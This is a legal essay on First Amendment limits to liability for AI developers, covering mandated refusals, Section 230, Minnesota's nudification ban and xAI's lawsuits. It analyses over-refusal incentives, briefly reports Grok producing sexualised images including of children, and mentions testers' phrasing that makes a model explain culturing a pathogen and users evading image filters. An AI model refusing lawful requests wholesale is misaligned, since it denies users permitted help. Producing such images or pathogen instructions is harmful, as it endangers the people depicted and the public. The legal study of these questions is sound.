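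*Pappert* helps with the problem of who can sue. The court let a civil liberties group and a non-profit subscriber bring the case because they had lost access to lawful websites. A user could make the same argument against a mandated refusal, but *Pappert* doesn't bind other courts, and the user would first have to persuade a court that people have a right to receive a chatbot's output.

### The mushroom book

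In 1988 two mushroom enthusiasts relied on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to decide what was safe to eat. Both became critically ill and needed liver transplants. They sued the book's American publisher, G.P. Putnam's Sons, which had bought finished copies from a British company and neither written nor edited the text.

In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), which Open Casebook's *Products Liability* reprints, a federal appeals court ruled for the publisher. The court reasoned that a book's paper and binding may be a product but its ideas are not, and that strict liability for ideas could deter people from sharing them. The plaintiffs proposed a narrower rule, limited to books that give instructions for dangerous activities, but the court thought that line would be too hard to draw. It also refused to require publishers to check their books for accuracy or to warn readers that a book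 was incomplete and not fully reliable. A publisher, it reasoned, couldn't know which warnings were needed without analysing the contents.

A chatbot that identifies mushrooms from a description does much the same job as the encyclopedia in *Winter*. If that ruling applied, a user poisoned by the chatbot's advice couldn't claim that the answer was a defective product, and the developer would have less reason to refuse all questions about wild food.

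The opinion also provides a basis for a counterargument. Earlier courts had treated aeronautical charts as products, and the *Winter* court accepted this because a chart is a technical tool, more like a compass than a book about compasses. The court suggested that software might also be a product when it fails to produce the result it was designed for. A navigation system easily fits that description. A general chatbot is more like the encyclopedia when it explains photosynthesis, but calculating a dose for a particular patient makes it more like the compass.

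Another difference is that Putnam didn't write the mushroom book, whereas an AI developer built the system that wrote the answer. The court also recognised that a publisher may take on a duty to check, citing a case in which the magazine *Good Housekeeping* could be liable because it had put its seal of approval on a product. A developer that advertises its chatbot as a reliable medical adviser might take on a similar duty. Courts are much less sympathetic to a publisher that admits it intended its manual for criminals, as in *Rice v. Paladin* (1997).

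*Winter* is mainly a decision about California tort law, which the judges interpreted with the First Amendment in mind. A legislature could replace that tort law with a statute. A court would then have to return to *Smith* to decide whether the Constitution itself forbids strict liability for ideas.

### Knowing that some users will do harm

An AI developer can hardly deny knowing that people misuse its models. Two recent Supreme Court decisions address how much that kind of general knowledge matters legally.

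*Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023) arose from an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub that killed 39 people. Relatives of one victim sued Twitter, Facebook and Google under a federal law that covers anyone who knowingly provides substantial assistance to terrorism. They alleged that the companies had known for years that the group used their platforms to recruit and had done too little to stop it. The Court unanimously dismissed the claim because the companies had offered the group the same services as everyone else, their recommendation software treated its posts like any others, and nothing tied them closely to the nightclub attack.

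In *Cox Communications v. Sony Music*, the internet provider had more specific knowledge. Record companies had sent Cox more than 163,000 notices about customers who were sharing pirated music. They argued that Cox kept those customers to protect subscription revenue while cutting off people who didn't pay their bills, and a jury awarded $1 billion, according to Harness IP's *The Supreme Court Narrows Contributory Copyright Liability for ISPs* (2026). The Supreme Court ruled for Cox on March 25, 2026. It held that a provider is liable for contributing to its customers' infringement "only if it intended that the provided service be used for infringement", as quoted in Morrison Foerster's *Supreme Court Narrows Internet Service Providers’ Potential Liability for Contributory Copyright Infringement*. A copyright owner can prove this intent by showing that the provider encouraged infringement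 or sold a service tailored to it.

All nine justices agreed on the result, but Schmitz (2026), in *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment, et al*, lists only seven in the majority. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, would have allowed liability on other grounds, including material contribution to the infringement. AIPLA, an association of intellectual property lawyers, took the same position, according to its *Supreme Court Issues Unanimous Decision in Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music* (2026).

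By analogy, a developer that sells a general-purpose chatbot isn't responsible for a poisoning just because it knew that some customers would ask about poisons. A company that marketed a model to criminals as a hacking assistant would be much more likely to be held liable, because its service is tailored to wrongdoing.

The analogy is weaker when the model has helped with the harmful act. Cox supplied the same connection to every subscriber, and Twitter's software didn't write the Islamic State's posts. A chatbot writes its answer for one person, sometimes after that person has described a plan. That could supply the close link that was missing in *Taamneh*. It would still be unclear whether the company knew anything, because in most cases no employee reads the conversation before the harm occurs.

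Neither decision restricts what a legislature can do, because *Taamneh* interpreted an anti-terrorism statute and *Cox* interpreted copyright law. They show that courts are reluctant to infer broad liability that Congress hasn't clearly imposed, but the AI LEAD Act would impose such liability expressly.

### Bookshop or author?

The case for extending *Smith* to AI starts with scale. Suppose a chatbot gives 100 million answers a day. A reviewer who spent one minute on each could check 480 in an eight-hour shift, so the developer would need more than 200,000 reviewers every day, and users would wait a long time for replies. If the developer is strictly liable for the answers it can't check, it will offer fewer of them, which harms everyone who uses the service.

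A developer can check answers with software, which the bookseller in *Smith* could not do with his books in 1959. This is a serious objection to a simple comparison between them. But the software will miss some forbidden requests and block some harmless ones, and the developer has to trade one kind of mistake against the other. In a hypothetical service, 10 million people a day ask about biology and 100 of them want something forbidden. At one setting, the classifier stops 90 of the 100 and wrongly blocks 10,000 harmless questions. At a stricter setting, it stops 99 and wrongly blocks 200,000. The stricter setting therefore stops nine more forbidden requests and blocks 190,000 more harmless questions, or about 21,000 for each extra request stopped. A company that pays a large penalty for every miss and nothing for a wrongful block will choose the stricter setting. It will then allow only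 the answers its classifier is confident about, much as the bookseller kept only the books he had read.

Defenders of liability have a better objection, which is that the developer helps produce the text. The bookseller didn't know what was in the book because somebody else had written it. The developer created its own ignorance of what is in the answer by building a system that writes without supervision, choosing the training data, and deciding how much testing to do before release, so holding it responsible is less obviously unfair.

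That is a good argument for requiring care from developers, but a weaker one for strict liability, because the Court required recklessness even for Counterman, who wrote his own messages. It also overlooks the reading public, whom *Smith* mainly sought to protect from finding fewer books in the shops. A user who can't get a lawful answer is in the same position as those readers, regardless of how the developer came to be ignorant.

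All of this depends on users having a constitutional interest in the answers that models refuse to give. If Salib is right that this interest is weak, the comparison with food becomes much more persuasive, and a legislature may demand the highest standard of care even if developers then refuse too many requests. *Smith* limits what the state may do to distributors only when the speech they would otherwise carry is protected, so it can't settle whether AI output is protected speech.

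Section 230 protects AI developers less than it protects social media companies. It covers only information from *another* provider, and anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing information counts as a provider of it. In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), a federal appeals court held that a flat-sharing site had helped to develop its users' unlawful preferences because it made them answer questions about sex, sexual orientation and children. Accusearch, the company that sold telephone records, lost its Section 230 defence for a similar reason. A chatbot usually contributes far more to its answers than either company contributed to its content. At a 2023 Supreme Court hearing in a case against Google, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that the law would not protect AI-generated text. Ron Wyden and Christopher Cox, the law's two main authors, have taken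 the same view.

A developer could respond that its model only rearranges other people's text in reply to a user's prompt. This is more convincing when the chatbot quotes a web page or translates the tenant's letter than when it composes an essay. The argument also conflicts with the claim that the output is the developer's own expression. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a federal appeals court reasoned that if a platform's recommendations are its own speech under *Moody*, they can't also be somebody else's information under Section 230. An AI company that wins First Amendment protection for its output as its own speech may therefore weaken its Section 230 defence.

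Whether Section 230 covers chatbots matters most for state laws, because Section 230 overrides conflicting state claims. If it covered chatbots, it might block some private suits under California's SB 243. It wouldn't block prosecutions under the GUARD Act, because the Act would create federal crimes and Section 230 doesn't limit federal criminal law.

### One answer, a known pattern, or a careless design

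Laws can hold a developer responsible for quite different things, and *Smith* doesn't treat them alike.

| What the company is liable for | What a court has to find | Does *Smith* forbid it? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| One forbidden answer | The model produced it | Yes for criminal penalties, if the law would also suppress protected answers; probably for heavy civil ones | The AI LEAD Act's strict liability, when the "defect" is an answer |
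| A pattern it knew about | The company knew of the failure, or recklessly disregarded it, and left it in place | No, if the knowledge is specific enough | The GUARD Act's criminal offences |
| A careless design | A reasonable company would have built or tested the model differently | No, but the Court left the limits open | The AI LEAD Act's design claims |

Strict liability for a single answer is closest to the Los Angeles ordinance the Court struck down. That ordinance was criminal, so a state could argue that civil damages are different. That is difficult to argue after *Sullivan*, which treated a large libel judgment as a restriction on speech that could be at least as intimidating as a criminal fine. Minnesota's law on fake nude images raises this question directly, because it also does not require proof of knowledge.

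Knowledge of a pattern is harder to define. A developer with good statistics may know that one harmful answer in a million gets past its filters. But any bookseller with a large stock could have guessed that something in it was obscene. If such a guess had counted as knowledge, the shop owner in *Smith* would have gone to jail. A developer should therefore not be liable merely for knowing its overall error rate.

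It's different if outside testers report that a particular phrasing reliably gets the model to explain how to culture a pathogen, and the company does nothing for three months. The company then knows roughly as much as a bookseller who has been told which book is obscene and where it's shelved. *Smith* wouldn't prevent punishment, and recklessness would probably be enough under *Counterman*. The company would have to fix that failure, which it could do without refusing every question about viruses.

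A knowledge rule does give companies a reason not to look for failures. A developer that reviews conversations and pays people to find flaws will learn about more failures than one that doesn't, and a plaintiff can use what it learned against it. Prodigy had the same problem. Frankfurter's warning about studious ignorance helps counter this incentive, as does the general principle that deliberately avoiding the truth can count as knowing it. A legislature could go further and briefly protect a company from liability while it repairs a flaw it has found and reported.

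Liability for careless design does not require proof of what the company knew, because the test is what a reasonable company would have done. The Constitution permits this standard in at least some speech cases. Under *Gertz*, states may hold publishers liable for negligently libeling private people. *Counterman* rejected a similar standard for criminal threats, so liability for carelessness is much more likely to survive a constitutional challenge in a civil damages suit than in a prosecution.

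Some design claims have little to do with the content of the model's answers. A plaintiff might object to missing age checks, as in *Garcia*, or to a crisis button that didn't work. *Smith* has little bearing on those claims, though an age check may burden speech in other ways. A claim that the model should have refused a request does depend on the content of the answer, and fear of a jury may then have much the same effect as strict liability. In theory, a negligence standard should protect a company that answers the student's question about flu, since a reasonable company would answer it. But the company can't be sure a jury will agree after someone has died, and it has to pay its lawyers even if it wins.

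Whether California's SB 243 conflicts with *Smith* depends on how a court reads its rule on suicide content. If the court reads it as a duty to maintain a sensible protocol, the law resembles a rule about careful design and *Smith* probably doesn't invalidate it. If the court treats each failure of the chatbot as a violation, whatever the operator knew, the operator is much closer to the position of the Los Angeles bookseller and could easily choose to block the essay on *Romeo and Juliet*.

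## What is at stake in the Minnesota nudification case?

A Minnesota case tests strict liability more directly than California's law does. Minnesota has banned "nudification", the use of software to turn an ordinary picture of a real person into a realistic one showing their intimate parts. Read literally, the law makes a company liable whenever a user gets such a picture from its product, even if the company didn't know about it and had tried to prevent it. Elon Musk's AI company xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok and the image tool Grok Imagine, sued Minnesota's attorney general, Keith Ellison, in July 2026. In October, a federal appeals court paused enforcement without giving reasons.

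### The wording of the ban

The Minnesota Legislature's *Chapter 72--H.F.No. 1606*, known as HF 1606, forbids anyone who owns or controls a website, app or other service to "allow a user to access, download, or use" it to nudify an image or video, or to "nudify an image or video on behalf of a user". An image or video counts as nudified only if it shows an intimate part that did not appear in an original image of an identifiable person, and is so realistic that a reasonable person would believe the part belongs to that person.

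The legislature borrowed its definition of "intimate part" from the state's sexual assault laws. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office quotes it as "the primary genital area, groin, inner thigh, buttocks, or breast" in *Attorney General Ellison files opposition to latest X.AI attempt* (2026). That list makes sense for deciding when an unwanted touch is a crime, but when applied to pictures, it includes body parts people routinely show at the beach.

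The attorney general can seek up to $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use. Anyone depicted can also sue for up to three times their actual damages, plus punitive damages and legal fees. The law doesn't penalise users. It exempts software that requires "technical skill", meaning substantial artistic or technological judgement by a human creator. Professional photo-editing software is therefore probably exempt, but a tool that works from a typed sentence is not. The law has no exception for consent, satire or news, and a company can be liable even if it didn't know about the image or took reasonable precautions.

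xAI calls this strict liability in its complaint, Constantin (2026) reports in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*. The state could point to the word "allow" in response, since a company with good filters could argue that it did not *allow* a picture that a user obtained by evading them. But the rule against nudifying an image on a user's behalf doesn't contain that word, and it is a fairly good description of what an image generator does. Minnesota courts might still read a knowledge requirement into the law. A federal court has less freedom to do so, because it can adopt a narrower reading of a state law only if the wording readily permits it.

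The penalty gives companies a strong reason to refuse borderline requests. If a developer earns one cent from an edited picture and a violation costs the maximum of $500,000, producing the picture pays only if the chance of a violation is below 1 in 50 million. A court could impose far less, but the developer can't rely on that.

### Bikinis, bare chests and satire

xAI argues that HF 1606 is overbroad and restricts speech because of its content. It also objects that the law covers some consensual images and makes it responsible for what users create in spite of its safeguards, according to Ticong (2026), in *Minnesota’s AI ‘Nudification’ Law Already Changed Grok*. Reason's *Minnesota’s nudification ban could punish people over parodies and stripped-down selfies* (2026), an article in a libertarian magazine, supports the challenge with several examples, some of them from the technology writer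 Mike Masnick.

The most convincing example is a woman who uploads a photo of herself in a winter coat to see how she would look in a bikini. The edited picture is realistic, shows an identifiable person, and will normally include her inner thighs, which the original did not. Her consent makes no difference under the law's text. A clothing shop that let customers try on swimwear this way would risk a penalty for each customer. A customer could in theory sue the shop over a picture she had asked for, though she would struggle to prove damage.

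Minnesota could reply that "nudify" ordinarily means making someone look nude, and that a court should read the definition consistently with that meaning. Judges sometimes interpret definitions this way, but doing so is harder here because the legislature expressly included the inner thigh.

It is less clear whether the law covers pictures of shirtless men. Reason thinks it does, and "breast of a human being" isn't limited to women, but many people wouldn't call a man's chest an intimate part. Masnick's example is a fake picture President Trump posted of himself, Vice President Vance and others swimming in the Lincoln Memorial's reflecting pool. Few viewers would believe the swim took place, but the legal test is whether a reasonable person would believe the *body part* belongs to the man. HF 1606 leaves open whether an absurd setting prevents that belief.

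Masnick also mentions a fake video from the television comedy *South Park*, in which Trump wanders naked through a desert. This example is weaker because his genitals have eyes and speak, so hardly anyone would think they were his. The studio's professional software may also qualify for the technical skill exemption. But that exemption depends on how much skill the software requires, not on how much the user has, so it would not help a satirist who types a similar but more realistic joke into Grok.

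Other pictures clearly fall outside the ban. A crude cartoon of a naked mayor isn't realistic, and a nude of an invented woman doesn't show an identifiable person. A company that blocked all nude images in Minnesota would therefore refuse much more than the law requires.

A few examples of harmless uses won't win an overbreadth challenge. In its *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI’s Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026), the attorney general's office argues that xAI effectively concedes that the law has many constitutional applications and can't show that the unconstitutional ones outweigh them. Impressive figures support the state, including a victims' organisation's statement that more than 24 million people used "nudify" apps in a single month. xAI would need evidence of how often people use the same kinds of tools to make swimwear pictures, satire and other lawful images.

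xAI has a better argument that the law is content-based, since whether a company has broken it depends on what the picture shows. Ellison's office describes the law as a ban on "AI technology products", but after *Chiles v. Salazar* that label is unlikely to settle the matter. The description fits some products better than others. The state's brief quotes the advertising slogan "Undress Any Girl You Want", and an app sold that way has an obvious harmful purpose. A general image editor has many lawful uses, so a rule about what it may produce looks more like a restriction on speech.

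### Why the state targets the tool

Three women victimized by the same man testified to a Minnesota House committee in February 2026, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office. One of them, Jessica Guistolise, learned in 2024 that the man, whom she had trusted for more than 20 years, had taken a family photo from her private Facebook account and used it to make pornographic images and videos. He had done the same to over 80 other women. Guistolise doesn't know where the images are. Another victim, Megan Hurley, missed two months of work and went into debt while she tried to recover and to help find and notify the others.

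Legislators also heard evidence that punishing users isn't enough. More than half of victims don't know who made the images, and people can post them anonymously and spread them so quickly that removing them is nearly impossible. These facts support the least-cost avoider argument for making the company responsible. The House passed the bill 132 to 1, and the Senate passed it 65 to 0.

The state argues that the problem extends beyond apps designed for undressing people. It cites an estimate that Grok produced about 3 million photorealistic sexualised images in the 11 days after a new editing feature appeared, including about 23,000 of children. Many of these images may not violate the law, because a sexualised image doesn't necessarily meet Minnesota's definition of a nudified one. If one in a hundred did, there would still be about 30,000 violations in those 11 days.

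xAI says that it already prohibits such images and that Grok Imagine has "rigorous protections" against them. It has also begun suing users who it alleges evaded those protections, as MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026) reports. xAI itself faces suits from children, from two Arkansas families and from a British member of Parliament. The state's brief notes that its parent company, SpaceX, has set aside over half a billion dollars for these and other claims. xAI could point to that sum as evidence that existing law already gives it a strong reason to block the images. The state's answer is that lawsuits come after the harm, and that many victims are in no position to bring one.

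Under strict scrutiny, the main question would be whether a narrower law could achieve Minnesota's goal. The federal Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. But because it deals with publication, it does little about a man who makes the images and keeps them. The U.S. Justice Department told the court in August that Minnesota's law reaches further than federal law and that heavy state rules could slow the AI industry. Constantin reports that the department took no side on whether the judge should block the law.

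Minnesota case law suggests what a narrower law might contain. In *State v. Casillas* (2020), the Minnesota Supreme Court upheld a ban on sharing private sexual images, partly because the ban applied only to people who shared an image intentionally and without the subject's consent, and because it had exceptions, including one for matters of public interest. HF 1606 has no comparable limits.

Some limits on the ban would be easy to add, including an exception for satire and a safe harbour for companies that test their filters and promptly repair them. A consent exception is harder because image software can't tell whether the woman in a photo agreed to the edit, and a man who wants a fake nude of a colleague can claim that she did. The exception might therefore be worthless without an identity check, which would burden lawful users. This is a reasonable argument for leaving out consent, but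 not for having the ban cover the inner thigh.

### Whose speech would xAI be defending?

The state argues in its brief that xAI has no First Amendment interest at stake but that "its users do". Ellison has also asked the judge to dismiss the case, arguing that the company can't sue on its users' behalf, according to MLex's *xAI can't sue Minnesota over nude deepfake ban on behalf of users* (2026).

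The state is probably right that users have a stronger speech claim to the pictures than xAI does. Users supply the photo and the instruction, and xAI can hardly claim that nudified images express its own message when its policies forbid them. But Minnesota assigns the speech interest to users and the penalty to the company, so it comes close to describing its own law, HF 1606, as collateral censorship in Balkin's sense. Wu would probably classify the law as direct censorship because it applies only to the provider.

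If xAI couldn't raise its users' rights, it is unclear who would, since few people would hire a lawyer over being refused a swimwear picture. The *Garcia* ruling on this point favours xAI but doesn't bind the Minnesota court. xAI also has an injury of its own, since it would have to pay the penalties.

### What changed for users in Minnesota

xAI says that it disabled nudification for users in Minnesota and added restrictions to Grok Imagine that apply only there. It also reported an increase of more than 10 per cent in moderation of image-editing prompts from the state, according to Ticong. These are the company's own statements, and it benefits from showing that the law is a burden. Ticong reports that the judge took the changes into account, but they don't establish how much lawful use xAI blocked.

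The 10 per cent figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many prompts Grok was already blocking. Suppose it had been blocking 50 of every 1,000 editing prompts from Minnesota. A 10 per cent increase would then mean about 5 more blocked prompts per 1,000. Those could include both attempts to undress a classmate and requests for beach pictures.

xAI's own policy makes this distinction important. If the additional blocks stopped images that the policy already prohibited but the filters had missed, the law was working as intended. If they stopped pictures that the policy allowed, they support the company's complaint about overbreadth. Someone would have to examine a sample of the blocked prompts to find out.

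The attorney general's office used the changes against xAI, telling the judge that the company's losses appeared minor because it "can adjust its tool to avoid the issue". That may be a fair answer to a claim about money, but it doesn't help a user who wanted a lawful picture that the adjusted tool refuses to make.

The benefits are also uncertain. FOX 9's *Musk vs. Minnesota on nudification law* reported around the time of the August hearing that some apps were still making explicit AI images. If well-known companies comply while the worst apps ignore the ban, the law burdens lawful users and helps victims less. But the law had been in force for less than three weeks, so the report is only early evidence of what enforcement could achieve.

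### Two defeats and a one-sentence order

Governor Tim Walz signed HF 1606 on May 7, 2026, to take effect on August 1. xAI did not sue until July 27, and it asked for an emergency order two days later. On July 31, Judge Donovan Frank refused to block the law before it took effect, reasoning in *Order* (2026) that such a delay "suggests that harm is not immediate".

On September 4 Frank also denied a preliminary injunction, which would have blocked enforcement during the lawsuit. Frank found that the balance of harms and the public interest "tips steeply in favor of the State", according to *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026), and noted that xAI didn't dispute the state's interest in curbing the images.

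Frank did not discuss whether xAI was likely to win its constitutional claim, as AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* notes. The decision therefore doesn't set a precedent that such a law is constitutional. The state had argued that xAI had to prove irreparable harm separately, even if it was likely to win on the First Amendment. The state relied on *Maixner v. Eidsness*, a 2026 decision from the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Minnesota.

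xAI appealed the same day, and on October 2 the Eighth Circuit paused enforcement while the appeal continues. Its order was one sentence long and gave no explanation, according to Carmenaty (2026), in *Federal appeals court pauses Minnesota’s AI “nudification” ban*. Courts normally consider the likelihood of success before granting such a request, so the judges may have found xAI's constitutional argument plausible. They may also have disagreed with Frank about the delay. The order is weak evidence of how the court will eventually rule.

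The pause may not remove all the pressure on xAI. An injunction normally binds only the parties to a case, and Ellison is the only defendant. People whose pictures appear in nudified images might still be able to sue under the law's private right of action, so a cautious company has a reason to keep its Minnesota restrictions.

### What the appeal could settle

First Amendment scholar Jeff Kosseff (2026) writes in *Musk's Minnesota Deepfake Fight Could Define AI's First Amendment* that the appeal could decide what state of mind the government must prove before it holds an AI company liable. The Eighth Circuit had not yet reviewed the case when he wrote this on November 4.

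xAI would probably rely on *Smith v. California*, which rejected strict criminal liability for booksellers. If the Eighth Circuit agreed that Minnesota had to prove knowledge or recklessness, the ruling would bind federal trial courts in seven Midwestern and Southern states. It would also make the AI LEAD Act's strict liability harder to defend when the alleged defect is an answer or a picture. If the court accepted strict liability, other legislatures could copy Minnesota's model, and companies would have to price in every failure of their filters.

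The court could also rule for xAI on narrower grounds. It might hold that HF 1606 covers too many harmless pictures, a problem the legislature could fix by shortening the list of body parts and adding exceptions. That ruling would leave strict liability undecided. Or the court might decide only whether xAI waited too long and would suffer irreparable harm, and return the constitutional questions to Frank. Even a ruling on the First Amendment would be provisional, because in an appeal over a preliminary injunction the court considers who is *likely* to win.

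A win for either side would not settle what a chatbot may write. A nudified picture misrepresents a particular person and can injure them as soon as others see it. A chatbot's answer to the biology student's question about flu is true and depicts nobody, and any danger depends on what a reader later does with it. A court could uphold Minnesota's law on the grounds of victims' privacy and dignity without deciding whether a state may restrict accurate scientific information.

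The case also reveals little about laws against catastrophic harm. Nudification is common enough that legislators can hear from victims and researchers can estimate its scale. A state trying to prevent a biological attack has to rely much more on predictions, which makes it harder to prove that a particular refusal is necessary. But a single failure could kill thousands of people, so the state would have a stronger reason to penalise companies even for mistakes they didn't know about.

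## Does a required refusal compel the developer to speak?

In Minnesota, xAI objects to a law that forbids its products to make certain pictures. When it sued Colorado earlier, in April 2026, it objected instead that the state would make its chatbot, Grok, express views the company rejects. The First Amendment limits the state's power to compel speech as well as its power to restrict it, so a developer might try to use the rule against compelled speech to resist a mandated refusal.

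Whether a required refusal compels the developer to speak depends on what the law demands. In the case of the sixteen-year-old's essay on *Romeo and Juliet*, a state could forbid chatbots to describe methods of suicide, or make them display the number of a crisis line. It could also require developers to retrain their models to present suicide as never justified, or to publish how often their models refuse and why. Courts would apply different rules to these laws, though critics might call all of them censorship.

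| What the law demands | Example | Main doctrine | Likely test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Produce no output of a kind | No descriptions of suicide methods | Restriction on speech | Strict scrutiny, if the output is protected speech |
| Display a set message | A crisis line number | Compelled disclosure (*Zauderer*, *NIFLA*) | Lenient for undisputed facts about a product, stricter otherwise |
| Retrain the model toward a stated view | Suicide is never justified | Compelled speech and editorial control (*Wooley*, *Hurley*, *303 Creative*, *Moody*) | Strict scrutiny, if training is expression |
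| Disclose how refusals work | Blocking rules and the number of blocked requests | Compelled disclosure | Unsettled |

### Forbidding an answer and dictating one

A ban on describing suicide methods restricts the developer's speech without compelling it to express a message. When its chatbot replies "I can't help with that," the developer hasn't expressed the state's opinion of suicide, just as a newspaper that drops a censored story hasn't endorsed the censor. The ordinary tests for speech restrictions therefore apply.

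The developer would gain little by calling the refusal compelled speech. In *Riley v. National Federation of the Blind* (1988), a case about charity fundraisers, the Supreme Court saw no constitutional difference between compelling speech and compelling silence. The label could even weaken the developer's case, because a compelled speech claim usually needs a speaker with a message of its own. A challenge to a ban can also rely on the users' right to receive the answer.

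The state compels speech when it takes away the option of staying silent. New Hampshire prosecuted George Maynard, a Jehovah's Witness, for covering the motto "Live Free or Die" on his licence plate. In *Wooley v. Maynard* (1977), the Supreme Court held that the state couldn't make him display it. In *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023), it held that Colorado couldn't use an anti-discrimination law to make a designer create websites for same-sex weddings. A law that required chatbots to tell students that Romeo was wrong to die would face the same objection if the chatbot's words are the developer's speech.

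In July 2025, for example, President Trump ordered federal agencies to use only language models that are "neutral, nonpartisan" and free of "ideological dogmas." Barthold thinks the order may be constitutional because it covers only models the government itself uses, but he sees an obvious problem with a president imposing the same terms on every model.

A ban can also come close to a command if it covers only one side of a question. Suppose a law forbade chatbots to describe Juliet's death sympathetically. A developer would have to either train its model to take the unsympathetic view or have it refuse to help with the essay. It would be choosing between the state's opinion and silence. A ban on describing methods doesn't have this defect, because it leaves every opinion about the play available.

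### Crisis lines and warnings

The First Amendment protects businesses less when the state makes them disclose facts about what they sell. Philip Zauderer, an Ohio lawyer, advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, but didn't mention that they might owe court costs. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court let Ohio require the missing information. Most disclosure laws pass the resulting test, which *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) summarises. The disclosure must be "purely factual and uncontroversial", reasonably related to a substantial government interest, and not unduly burdensome.

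The test became less dependable after *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018). California had required clinics that oppose abortion to post a notice about state-funded services, including abortion. The Court refused to apply *Zauderer*, partly because abortion is a controversial topic. But it said it wasn't questioning long-accepted health and safety warnings.

On that reasoning, the crisis line referral in California's SB 243 would probably be upheld. The phone number is a fact, and few people object to giving it to someone who is thinking of suicide. The developer's best reply is that *Zauderer* covers only commercial speech, and a conversation about Shakespeare isn't an advertisement. This reply is stronger if the law makes a companion chatbot recite the number mid-story, in its character's voice, than if the number appears in a banner beside the chat.

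A warning about the dangers of chatbots would be harder to defend. As Sokhansanj and Arnold recount, in 2019 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, upheld a city's notice about carrying phones in a pocket, which referred to federal radiation guidelines. It later rejected cancer warnings for acrylamide and the weedkiller glyphosate because scientists disagreed about the risk. A label declaring that AI companions cause depression would probably be rejected for the same reason unless the evidence became much firmer. A developer whose chatbot answers detailed medical questions could also argue that the GUARD Act's notice, which says that a chatbot provides no medical or legal "services", misleads people.

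Opponents of mandated refusals should be careful about attacking mandated warnings. Under strict scrutiny, a challenger often wins by pointing to a less restrictive law that would achieve the same goal, and a warning is less restrictive than a refusal because the user still gets the answer. If courts made warnings nearly impossible to require, challengers would lose one of their best examples of a less restrictive alternative.

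### Publishing the rules for refusals

A law requiring developers to explain their refusals could help users find out who is blocking them. But it would also compel speech, and the main test case so far is another xAI lawsuit.

California's AB 2013 requires developers to publish high-level summaries of their training data, including its sources, its approximate size, and whether it contains copyrighted or personal material. xAI sued around the time the law took effect in January 2026. On March 4 Judge Jesus Bernal declined to block it, according to Sokhansanj and Arnold. Bernal thought the summaries were probably commercial speech, since they help people compare products. He applied the stricter *Central Hudson* test instead of *Zauderer* because the law isn't aimed at misleading advertising. Under *Central Hudson*, a law must directly advance a substantial interest and be no more extensive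 than necessary. It was too early to say whether AB 2013 would meet that test, and xAI has appealed to the Ninth Circuit.

That court has ruled against laws that require companies to express opinions. In 2024 it blocked a California law that made social media companies report how they handle hate speech, misinformation and other contested categories, although it suggested that a state could require them to publish their existing policies. It also blocked a law that made online services assess the risk of children seeing harmful content.

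Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to ask for facts instead of judgements. A state could then require a developer to publish the rules of its biology classifier and the number of questions it blocked last month. Asking the developer to judge whether those refusals were "fair" would be riskier. Safety frameworks such as those under California's SB 53 fall between the two, since a company has to give its own assessment of catastrophic risk. That resembles the reports on children, though assessing how a model might help build a weapon requires less comment on other people's speech.

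### Training as editorial judgement

The demand to retrain a model raises a harder question, because nobody writes the model's answers in advance. Developers rely on cases about editors. Florida required newspapers that attacked a political candidate to print the candidate's reply. The Supreme Court struck down the law in *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974), holding that editors decide what goes into a newspaper. In *Hurley* (1995), it let the organisers of Boston's St Patrick's Day parade exclude a gay, lesbian and bisexual group, even though the organisers had admitted most other groups with little thought to a common theme.

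*Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) extended these cases to social media. Florida and Texas had restricted large platforms' power to remove or demote posts. The Court sent both cases back to the lower courts, but a majority explained that a platform expresses itself when it selects and arranges other people's posts under its own standards, and that a state may not interfere merely to get a better balance of views. As Barthold concedes, the ruling didn't strictly depend on this explanation, though the majority meant it to guide the lower courts.

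xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), which opened the Colorado case, applies the same reasoning to each stage of building a model. That covers everything from the selection of training data to the final filters. Engineers who write ideal answers to sample questions must decide, for example, whether a reply about the landmark case *Marbury v. Madison* should cite every relevant authority or only the main ones. The rubric for human raters may reward bluntness or penalise it. A system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives with every query, tells it what tone and principles to follow.

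The complaint illustrates the effect with basketball. In a simplified model, the link between "Jokić" and "basketball" has a strength of 0.6 and the link for "Gilgeous-Alexander" has 0.3, so the model names Nikola Jokić, the Denver star, as the best player. A developer from Oklahoma City could fine-tune the model on texts that favour Gilgeous-Alexander, who plays there, until his link reaches 0.9 and the model names him instead. Real models spread such associations over a vast number of values, but a developer can still push an answer in a chosen direction.

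The public seems to see developers this way too. When Google's Gemini produced pictures of Black Nazis and Asian Vikings in 2024, people blamed Google for the message, and Barthold thinks they were right to blame it.

### Is it a message or just a design?

The opposing view is that most training makes a product work. A developer that teaches its model to stop inventing facts is fixing a fault, much as a carmaker does when it adjusts the brakes. Salib also argues, using the corn rootworm as an example, that a model's answers are too unpredictable to express the company's message.

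One of xAI's own examples supports this side. A blogger told four chatbots that a petrol station was 100 feet away and asked whether to walk or drive there to get petrol for the car. Grok answered "Drive" and the others answered "Walk". xAI attributes the difference to "some form of eco-bias" in its rivals' programming, but a simpler explanation is that the other chatbots missed the need to bring the car. If a developer can mistake a reasoning error for an editorial position, a judge is unlikely to be better at telling the two apart.

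Barthold replies that art and editing have never required full control. Jackson Pollock didn't know where every drop of paint would land, and a librarian doesn't know every opinion on the shelves. These are good reasons to protect a model built to express something, but they don't show that every feature of a general-purpose model is expressive.

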